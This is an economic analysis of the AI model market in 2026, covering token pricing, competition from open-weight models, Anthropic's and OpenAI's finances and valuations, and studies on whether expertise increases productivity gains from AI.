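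Falling prices don't prove that competition has pushed them down to cost, because costs are falling too. If OpenAI now spends 80% less on running Luna, it could cut the price by 80% and keep the same margin. OpenAI attributed part of the July cut to greater efficiency. There are also signs of pressure from rivals. According to Woolf, OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task shows that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut. By September Luna, a closed model, had a lower list price than DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash, one of the leading open-weight models. Franzen lists V4.1 Flash at $0.15 and $0.60 in off-peak hours and double that at peak.

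List prices are a poor guide to what customers pay, mainly because of the discount on text that a model rereads. When Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September, the list prices in the table stayed the same, but the charge for rereading fell from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. Suppose that out of a million tokens 960,000 are reread, 30,000 are new and 10,000 are the model's output:

- Fable 5: $0.96 + $0.30 + $0.50 = $1.76
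- Fable 5.1: $0.24 + $0.30 + $0.50 = $1.04

The bill is 41% smaller, although the headline price is unchanged. Woolf estimates a saving of 70–75%, assuming that rereading accounts for 96–99% of spending on coding jobs. In the calculation above, rereading accounts for 96% of the tokens but only 55% of the spending, so buyers should work out their saving from their own invoices.

Even an accurate price per token doesn't show how many tokens a task takes. Reuters reported in July that token prices had fallen over the past year while the cost of completing a task was rising, as AI companies moved customers from flat subscriptions to charges based on use.

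### Whether buyers move

The clearest evidence that models are interchangeable would be customers switching between them over small differences in price. Some developers can switch easily. Woolf describes changing the model behind a coding tool as changing a setting. Others buy through a gateway, a service that gives them access to many models through one connection. OpenRouter and Vercel run two well-known gateways, and their records are among the few public sources on who switches.

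Those records show a big move towards open-weight models. Nagle (2025) reported in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that closed models had about 80% of the usage on OpenRouter and 96% of the revenue. In the OpenRouter figures that Nicolas compiled, open-weight models had 32% of paid tokens by January 2026. Their share passed half in April, peaked at 79% in early July and was 70% in October.

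Closed models still received roughly 72% of the spending on OpenRouter in October, with only 30% of the tokens. A million tokens cost an average of $0.52 from closed models and $0.084 from open-weight ones. Out of a million tokens, the 300,000 that went to closed models therefore cost about 15.6 cents, and the 700,000 that went to open-weight models cost about 5.9 cents. Neither share alone is enough to judge how far open-weight models have displaced closed ones.

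Nicolas argues that nobody would pay six times as much for an interchangeable product, and points out that the price ratio was only 4.3 in January. But the averages cover different kinds of work. Someone who sends hard programming jobs to Opus and bulk sorting to a tiny open-weight model raises the ratio without paying more for the same work. The ratio hasn't risen steadily either, since Nagle had already found a ratio of about six in 2025. However, closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter did fall, from 96% to 72%.

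The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud to estimate a short-run elasticity just above one. At that level, a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells a little over 10% more, and its revenue hardly changes. Under Bertrand competition, the elasticity would be enormous. Short-run estimates may understate the response, since a company may need months to test and approve a replacement, and the move on OpenRouter took most of a year.

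People who use gateways aren't typical buyers, because they have already chosen a service designed to make switching easy. Nagle estimated that OpenRouter handled only about 1% of world spending on models bought this way. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter's figures but decided not to rely on them, partly because they are skewed towards models that developers can't easily buy elsewhere. Among ordinary companies, the trend may even be in the opposite direction. Nicolas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together take 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier.

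Companies that stay with the same two suppliers can still switch to those suppliers' cheaper models. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a firm that handles business payments, showing that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to the mid-forties as companies defaulted to smaller ones. It also reports that token use had risen by 50% since July while prices had fallen by 41%. If both figures cover the same customers, total spending fell by about 11%, because 1.5 × 0.59 is 0.885. According to Woolf, the cost per token on Vercel's gateway has dropped to 43.3% of its April level, but total spending there has risen. Vercel's gateway customers are mostly software developers, who seem to find new uses for cheap tokens faster than the average business does.

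### The ceiling that open-weight models set

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that open-weight models cap what model companies can charge. The weights are free, so a company that sells access to an open-weight model has few costs besides computers and staff. Several companies usually sell the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists more than two dozen that sell GLM-5.3. This is close to the Bertrand conditions, under which competition pushes prices down to cost. A closed model can cost more than an open-weight one, but only by as much as customers value whatever it does better, plus what they would lose by switching.

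The adviser would pay up to $900 for a closed model that saves her six hours if it had no rival. Suppose an open-weight model appears that saves her five hours and costs $5 in tokens. Using it would leave her $745 better off, so she won't pay more than $155 for the closed model. That is $745 less than before, even if she has never tried the open-weight model.

Nicolas objects that this treats a closed model's lead as a fixed position to defend, when the question is "who stays ahead". A lead of three or four months is worthless if the company stops improving its models, but OpenAI and Anthropic release new top models about every eight weeks, half the time that open-weight developers need to catch up. The price premium moves to the new model each time. Tunguz (2026) described much the same cycle in July, with closed models pulling ahead and developers of open models copying them, but expected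 it to keep margins down.

The two arguments seem compatible. Suppose the next open-weight model saves the adviser six hours and the closed company's new model saves seven. She would gain $895 from the open-weight model and $1,050, before paying for it, from the closed one, so the most the company could charge is again $155. By staying one hour ahead, the company can keep charging for that hour, while the adviser or her clients keep the rest of the gain. If another closed company has an equally good model, the first can't charge even the $155. The company also can't stay ahead on this job indefinitely, because the report took only ten hours to begin with and no model can save more than that. Staying ahead is worth most in work where a better model can still do something new, such as long software projects or drug research.

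The price ceiling is lower for some buyers than for others because nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese. Nine developers, all Chinese, made the twelve highest-scoring large open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis list. The models' scores were close, from 318 to 341, so the ceiling doesn't depend on any one developer. A bank or defence supplier that won't use Chinese models has much less choice. Raschka ranks Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December, as the best American open-weight model. Closed models had reached its score 177 days before 3 December, a lag nearly twice Kimi K3.1 Pro's. Buyers that rule out Chinese models can therefore expect to pay more for closed ones.

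This concentration is fairly recent. Longpre and colleagues traced 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of them until late 2022. After that, volunteers and small groups accounted for much of the total, many of them adapting models that others had trained. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek alone had 9.6%. A hobbyist's download counts as much as a hospital's, so these figures measure popularity better than commercial importance. Still, only a few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, and everyone else's adaptations depend on those organisations continuing to publish their models.

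### The cost of a finished job

Nagle, who advises the Linux Foundation, an organisation that supports open-source software, found that developers often chose a closed model even when an open-weight one scored better and cost less. He and his co-author Daniel Yue estimated that buyers could save about $24.8 billion a year by choosing on price and measured performance alone, and suggested several reasons why they don't. Teams have built their procedures around how one model behaves. Some trust a familiar brand, or don't know that a better open-weight model has come out. Closed suppliers may also offer contractual assurances that nobody provides for a downloaded model.

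All of this fits a market in which customers are slow and cautious. But the $24.8 billion figure relies on benchmark scores capturing what buyers care about, and small differences in reliability add up over a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and one that does so 97% of the time would score nearly the same on a test of single steps. Over fifty steps, the first has about a 60% chance of making no errors, and the second has a 22% chance.

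Unreliable work also costs money to check. Suppose the adviser wants a model to extract and reconcile the figures behind a valuation, and each attempt takes her ten minutes to check, worth $25 of her time. If she finds a serious mistake she discards the result and runs the job again. The closed model uses 4 million tokens at the average OpenRouter price of $0.52 and gets the job right nine times in ten. The open-weight model uses 12 million tokens at $0.084, because it takes more attempts to work things out, and gets it right six times in ten. The cost of a finished job is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate:

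- Closed model: ($2.08 + $25) / 0.9 = $30.09
- Open-weight model: ($1.01 + $25) / 0.6 = $43.35

The open-weight model's tokens cost half as much per attempt, but each finished job costs $13 more. The model would have to succeed about 86% of the time to match the closed one. If a computer could check the results for free, the open-weight model would be cheaper, at $1.68 per finished job compared with $2.31 for the closed one. The success rates here are invented, but the pattern is general. Cheap models do best where mistakes are easy to detect, as in software that either passes its tests or doesn't. Where an expert has to read every draft, her time costs far more than the tokens, so a better model can be worth a high price.

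Open-weight models aren't always cheap per task either. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated in July that Kimi K3 cost $1.04 per task, about as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04. Those figures cover the tokens for a fixed set of tests, not the time people spend checking the results.

The adviser could check whether the two models are interchangeable for her own work by running old cases through both and recording how often she accepts the result and how long she spends on it. Fifty cases would be enough to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 60% one. She would need more than 500 cases for each model to distinguish 90% from 86%, the point at which the open-weight model breaks even, and both companies would have released something new before she finished. A large bank can afford to run such trials continuously, but a sole practitioner will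 probably go by reputation, which is one more reason why a closed model can keep its price for a while after an open-weight one has matched it.

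## Reading what the AI companies earn and what they need to earn

A model company that can charge more than its open-weight rivals makes a profit only if its revenue exceeds what it spends on compute, staff and the next model. Outsiders had to estimate those costs until the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. An American company going public must file a Form S-1, a prospectus that includes its accounts, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

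Anthropic wrote the prospectus in its *Form S-1* (2026) itself, and the cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes it a better source than a press release or a leak. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October, with results to the end of June, and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

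### One dollar of Anthropic's revenue

In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. About 43 cents went on everything else, including salaries and sales. That left 8 cents of operating profit, which is profit before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
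|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The third-quarter compute figure comes from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The first-quarter column comes from subtracting later quarters from totals for longer periods.

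Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and its spending on compute by 78%, so compute rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic attributes this mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that it bought at short notice and at higher prices. Those higher prices could explain almost all of the increase. If long-term contracts would have been a third cheaper, the quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute would have been $2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

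The company had an operating loss of $567 million after a $2.0 billion charge for matched donations. Without that charge, it would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion, again about 8 cents per dollar of sales. Compute costs rose by ten cents per dollar of sales from the second quarter, but other costs, excluding donations, fell from 43 cents to 33 because sales grew faster than they did.

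Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donations and the shares it gives to staff. That margin was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third, or roughly $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion. Donation matching may not continue at this rate, so leaving it out is reasonable. Paying staff in shares is a continuing cost to the other shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company.

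Anthropic's net loss is the figure most likely to mislead, because most of it reflects a rise in the value of the company's shares. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. A rise in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on terms that convert into shares, and those shares come to be worth $300. The company records a $200 loss because it now owes something worth $300, although it has paid nobody anything. The lender may record a gain. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter alone (Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

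Cash flow is a third measure. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its capital spending at only $482 million, which leaves free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, or 21% of revenue. Capital spending was low because Anthropic rented nearly all its computers, so other companies were paying for the buildings and chips. It has since begun buying some of its own chips, which will make the cash figures look worse.

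### What serving a customer costs

Gross margin leaves out most of Anthropic's compute, which goes mainly to research and training new models, so the 48 cents spent on compute in the second quarter doesn't imply a gross margin of 52%.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That is a gross margin of about 85%, higher than the "over 70%" that Nishball and colleagues had estimated for the spring. At that rate, 60 cents of the adviser's $4 in tokens would go on running the model. Kahn also says that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the same six months, which can't be right, because its compute bill for all purposes was about $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including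 salaries. If at most $2.4 billion of the compute bill went on serving customers, at least $6.5 billion, or nearly three-quarters, went on everything else.

Even the 85% leaves out a cost that other industries might count. Many customers buy Claude through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a share of each sale. Anthropic records that share as a sales and marketing expense, so it doesn't reduce the gross margin. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays figures from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters obtained in September. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about $351 million, or 16 cents on each dollar they sold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that 48% of revenue came through the marketplaces in the first half of 2026,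 up from 11% in 2023.

If the cloud companies still keep 16 cents, their fees come to nearly 8 cents for each dollar of Anthropic's total revenue. After paying those fees and the cost of serving customers, Anthropic would have about 78 cents left.

Anthropic keeps 78 cents of an extra dollar of sales, but that figure would show a firm hold on its customers only if the company could stop training new models and live off the old ones. It couldn't do so for long, because open-weight models are only three to eight months behind. Training is therefore a recurring expense, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo see as the main weakness of the business. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and they compare the model companies with EMI, which spent its scanner revenue on staying ahead.

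The accounts don't yet support the most pessimistic version of this. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it was a year earlier, while its spending on compute was 4.3 times as high. At the end of 2025 it was earning about two-thirds of a dollar for each dollar it spent on compute, so even the weaker third quarter was a large improvement. But the third quarter does show that the improvement can reverse within three months.

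### OpenAI, and how to count a partner's sale

OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so its figures come from press reports. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received, while Anthropic spent 85 cents. Each company decides what to leave out of its adjusted figures, so the two may not match exactly, but no plausible difference in definitions would close the gap.

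In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts for each dollar of revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited results for that year, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of over $8 billion, so it spent more than $2.70 per dollar. Neither company's 2025 accounts alone would have shown how far their finances could diverge in nine months.

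OpenAI's growth has also slowed. The Wall Street Journal found that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The flat run rate might mean that customers were using its models more at the lower prices it set over the summer, or that some had left.

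Only weeks earlier, newspapers had put the same run rate at $70 billion. In October, Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes the two methods, both of which American accounting rules permit. Suppose a bank pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $16. Under gross counting, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing costs. Under net counting, it reports $84 of revenue and no marketing costs. If its other costs are $74, its profit is $10 either way, but its profit margin is 10% under gross counting and about 12% under net counting. The choice of method changes reported revenue, growth rates and margins, but not profit or cash.

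Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud marketplaces as revenue, including the cloud companies' cut, on the grounds that it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI has told investors and staff that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That is true, but the amount is a small share of the total. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annual run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. If 48% of that came through marketplaces that kept 16%, the cloud companies' cut was about $6 billion a year, or 8% of the run rate.

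Changing the method makes a much bigger difference to OpenAI, probably because Microsoft no longer pays it anything for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells. Those sales count in full in a gross figure but add nothing to a net one. Anthropic was ahead by either method, with roughly $80 billion to OpenAI's $70 billion gross and about $74 billion to $50 billion net. Comparing Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one would overstate the lead at $30 billion.

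| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue in 2025 | over $2.70 | $2.60 |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Run rate, autumn of 2026 | about $80 billion, gross | about $50 billion, net |

### Promises to pay for compute

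A company's accounts record what it has already spent, and the notes list what it has committed to spend. Anthropic's commitments are far larger than its past spending. Rijo puts them at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. By Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with most of the rest due between then and 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments.

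Some of Anthropic's contracts bind it more firmly than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum that Anthropic must pay each cloud company: Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the capacity arrives. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Tully estimated that 70% of the infrastructure contracts in the October filing, by value, were non-cancellable.

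At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what Anthropic owes its suppliers over the next year alone. Kahn points out that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, so if a few firms cut back or left, a lot of expensive compute could sit idle.

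If Anthropic spends $69.8 billion on compute over the next twelve months, it will need $120 billion in revenue to keep bringing in $1.72 for each dollar of compute, as it did in the third quarter. That is 77% more than $68 billion, which is four times its third-quarter revenue. Sacra's run rate of $80 billion for October suggests that revenue has begun to grow toward that level. The calculation is approximate because some of the $69.8 billion will pay for equipment whose cost Anthropic will spread over several years, and because Anthropic will almost certainly buy more compute than it has already ordered.

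Anthropic has plenty of money to cover a bad year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion. Anthropic (2026) then priced its share sale at $83 a share and raised $79 billion before fees from the 956 million shares the company itself sold. Together, that is about $210 billion, enough to cover two years of its commitments at the average rate up to 2031. After that, the money has to come from customers or new investors.

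### Where the money goes

Anthropic, the most successful model company, spent 58 cents of every dollar it received in the third quarter on compute. Assuming marketplace fees stayed at last year's rate, about 66 cents of each dollar went to the companies that supply its computers and distribute its models.

The biggest cloud companies make money from AI models in several ways. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Amazon receives a fee for the use of its computers as well as a share of the sale, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues explain. Amazon has also invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. OpenAI depended even more on one supplier, with nearly half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 going to Microsoft, which is also an investor. An investor that is also a supplier can do well from a model company that never makes a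 profit, provided that somebody else keeps funding it. It may therefore accept a share price that would make no sense to anyone else, which is a reason to be cautious about using funding rounds to judge what the business is worth.

Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that these relationships also let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms, and that this might influence how they allocate compute and which products they promote. Google and Amazon both sell their own models.

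Much of the cloud companies' money goes to chip makers. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, $65.3 billion, was about 2.4 times the combined latest quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. That profit also comes from Nvidia's many other customers, including cloud companies that build data centres for their own purposes. Still, the comparison shows that much of the AI boom's profit goes to companies other than the model makers, and that much of it depends on money that investors and cloud companies are spending in advance of sales.

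Garicano and Saa-Requejo attribute the chip makers' position to a shortage that is hard to relieve. TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips with a process it calls N3. Citing a SemiAnalysis study from March 2026, they report that AI chips took 9% of N3 output in 2025 and were projected to take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. The chips also need special memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia and the large cloud companies have multi-year contracts with these firms, and a newcomer can't quickly get the same terms. Analysts expected the four largest cloud companies to invest $665 billion in 2026, and rents were rising even for Nvidia's older chips.

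The chip makers are rationing their output rather than raising prices until some buyers give up, as sellers normally would in such a shortage. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the chip makers are giving up some revenue now to build a larger market later. They conclude that the gains are flowing to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia, though buyers who hold contracts at the old prices must be getting some of them too.

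As long as compute is scarce, Anthropic's long contracts at old prices are an asset, and the third quarter showed what happens to a company that needs more compute than it has under contract. If the shortage ends, the contracts become a burden, because a rival can rent newer chips for less while Anthropic pays for what it ordered. Railways and fibre companies were caught in a similar way. Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat the chip shortage as a short-run problem.

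### What the share prices require

Profits so far are a poor guide to what investors are hoping for. Anthropic's shares sold above the expected range of $70 to $78. A fund manager quoted in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) called the $1.5 trillion valuation "too rich for our tastes", given the uncertainty about competition and the size of the market. Peterson, an economist at the University of Poitiers, calculated how much the companies would have to earn in ten years to justify such prices.

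Peterson started from funding rounds earlier in the year, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. The principle is that a business is worth all the cash it will ever produce, with later cash worth less than earlier cash. The formula is:

λP = [sum over years t = 1 to T of R₀ · (R_T/R₀)^(t/T) · m_t / (1 + r)^t] + q · R_T · m_T · (1 + g) / ((r − g) · (1 + r)^T)

The letters have these meanings and, in Peterson's main case, these values:

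- P is the price investors put on the company, and λ is the part of it that the business itself has to justify. λ is 1, or all of it.
- R₀ is the revenue run rate at the start, $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. R_T is annual revenue in the final year, which is what Peterson wants to find.
- T is the number of years, 10.
- m_t is the cash margin in year t, the part of revenue left after operating costs, taxes, research, training and investment. It rises evenly from m₀ = −10% at the start to m_T = 25% in year ten.
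- r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors demand for taking the risk, 15%.
- g is growth after year ten, 2% a year for ever.
- q is a multiplier for the value of everything after year ten. It is 1, or can be set lower by someone who doubts that the profits will last.

The part in square brackets is the value of the first ten years, and the rest is the value of all later years. Solving for R_T gives $1.321 trillion for OpenAI, which means growth of 49% a year for ten years. Some of the years on that path look like this:

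| OpenAI, $ billion | Revenue | Cash margin | Cash produced | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 36 | −6.5% | −2 | −2 |
| Year 5 | 178 | 7.5% | 13 | 7 |
| Year 8 | 592 | 18% | 107 | 35 |
| Year 10 | 1,321 | 25% | 330 | 82 |
| All years after year 10 | – | 25% | – | 641 |

The cash from the first ten years is worth $211 billion. The other $641 billion, 75% of the price, comes from cash that arrives after 2036. So a buyer who paid that price was betting mainly that OpenAI would have a strong and lasting position in a market that hardly existed five years ago.

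Anthropic needs $1.469 trillion by the same method, which brings the total for the two companies to $2.79 trillion. Peterson compares that total with a hypothetical $5 trillion of world spending in 2036 on AI software and services, including finished work. The two companies would have to collect 55.8% of that spending. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% cash margin, they would need $733 billion, or 14.7% of it.

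| Discount rate and final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | $2.79 trillion | 55.8% |
| 15% and 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion | $1.68 trillion | 33.5% |
| 10% and 25% | $571 billion | $638 billion | $1.21 trillion | 24.2% |
| 10% and 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion | 14.7% |
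| 15% and 25%, later years at half value | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion | $4.56 trillion | 91.1% |

The discount rate matters more than the margin because it affects both what future cash is worth today and what the business will be worth in year ten. At 15%, a dollar of cash in year ten is worth 25 cents today, and the business in that year is worth about 8 times its yearly cash. At 10%, the dollar is worth 39 cents and the business nearly 13 times its yearly cash. Together, these effects mean that the same cash in year ten supports a price about two and a half times as high at 10% as at 15%.

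Required revenue depends little on today's revenue. When Peterson doubled the starting figures and kept everything else the same, it fell by only 2–3%. Early losses matter more. In the table, OpenAI produces a little cash over its first five years, but the Financial Times reported that OpenAI itself projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Losses of that size would raise its required revenue to $1.632 trillion.

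Since Peterson's paper appeared in October, Anthropic has gone public at a higher price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and starting from four times its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $2.3 trillion in ten years under the formula's stricter settings, or $600 billion under the more generous ones. Those targets require growth of 42% or 24% a year. The valuation includes Anthropic's cash, which its sales don't have to justify, so the required revenue is perhaps a seventh lower. Anthropic also starts from a better position than the formula assumes, because its free cash flow was 21% of revenue in the first half and the formula starts at −10%. It would still have to keep that up while paying for the compute it has ordered.

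The calculation can't show whether the companies will reach these revenues or what investors believe. Some investors may accept a return below 15%, expect income from sources other than selling access to models, such as royalties, or think that AI will soon speed up AI research. Investors who also sell compute to the company have another reason to pay more. Also, the early prices were for preferred shares, which may carry protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying the price of one by the number of all shares can overstate the company's value.

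The $5 trillion is also an assumption. If the world spent $2.5 trillion, the lower requirement would be 29% of the total, and the higher one would be impossible to meet. Other sellers, including Google and the Chinese developers, would also need part of that spending.

Of $2.79 trillion in revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep about $700 billion a year at a 25% cash margin and pay the rest to suppliers, staff and governments. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep 2.2% of the total benefit from their innovations. If that held for AI, $700 billion of profit would imply a total benefit of about $32 trillion a year, roughly the size of today's American economy. Under the generous settings, the two companies would keep about $290 billion, which implies a benefit of $13 trillion. These estimates of the benefit are too high, because part of the cash is an ordinary return on investment, which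 Nordhaus didn't count. Still, the share prices imply either that AI will bring benefits on the scale of a large economy, most of which would go to users, or that the model companies will keep a far larger share than innovators usually have.

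## Checking whether expertise makes the models more useful

Even if most of the benefit of AI goes to its users, experts may not get more of it than anyone else. The adviser and a first-year trainee can buy the same model for $20. Her years of practice lose some of their value if the trainee can now write a valuation report as good as hers, but gain some if the model helps her more than it helps the trainee. Researchers have been running experiments on this since at least 2023 and have found evidence of both effects.

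### What an expert adds

The adviser does several things that the model doesn't do unprompted. She chooses the right problem, since an owner who asks what the business is worth may really want to know whether to buy out a partner. She supplies context that isn't in the files, such as that the biggest customer is the owner's cousin and will leave when the owner does. She checks the draft and notices that the forecast assumes faster growth than any shop on that street has ever had. She gets the result into use, which may mean sending it to the bank in the bank's format before the loan committee meets. She also takes responsibility for the work, so the client can sue her over mistakes.

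Experiments rarely test everything experts do. Usually the researchers choose the problem, hand out the documents and mark the answers, and a participant who gets the answer wrong loses at most a bonus. These experiments test only how well participants prompt the model and judge its draft. They can therefore find that expertise hardly matters because they leave out most of an expert's work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined records of real work, using AI classifiers to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent, a model that carries out a job of many steps, in this case by reading files, writing code and running programs. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

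### Comparing the gains

To find out whether expertise makes a model more useful, researchers can compare how much it helps people at each level of skill. If the gain grows with skill, experts benefit more, and if it shrinks, the model narrows the gap between experts and novices. The comparison takes four measurements, because researchers need to test both experts and novices with and without the model.

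The answer can also depend on whether the time saved is measured in hours or as a percentage. Suppose the trainee used to need 25 hours for a report and now needs 10, while the adviser has gone from 10 hours to 4. The trainee saves 15 hours and the adviser saves 6, but both save 60% of their time.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, hours per report | 25 | 10 | 15 hours saved |
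| Adviser, hours per report | 10 | 4 | 6 hours saved |
| Trainee, reports in a 40-hour week | 1.6 | 4 | 2.4 more reports |
| Adviser, reports in a 40-hour week | 4 | 10 | 6 more reports |

The trainee saved more hours, while the adviser gained more reports a week. Both improved by the same percentage, so the adviser is still two and a half times as fast. The percentage is the best guide here, because a client choosing between them cares how much work each can do in an hour.

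### Experiments on short tasks

The best-known early studies found that AI helped less skilled workers most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, but novices and less skilled workers improved by 30–34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Those who had started in the lower half of performance improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the upper half.

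Otis and colleagues found the reverse when they gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business assistant. Average revenue and profit didn't change significantly, but the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost. A support worker already has a customer's question, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide what to ask and which suggestions to act on. That difference may well explain the results, since choosing the problem and judging the answer are part of what an expert adds.

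Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in the autumn of 2025. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in the business, and wrote a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree with people who had less education.

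Scores are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary within a group. Without AI, the more educated group was ahead by 0.548, so its average member would have outscored roughly 71% of the other group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 and the more educated group's by 0.834. This shrank the gap by 0.408, to about 0.14, a quarter of its original size.

Some of the gain lasted when everybody then answered questions without AI. The less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, but they were still 0.2 standard deviations behind the more educated AI users.

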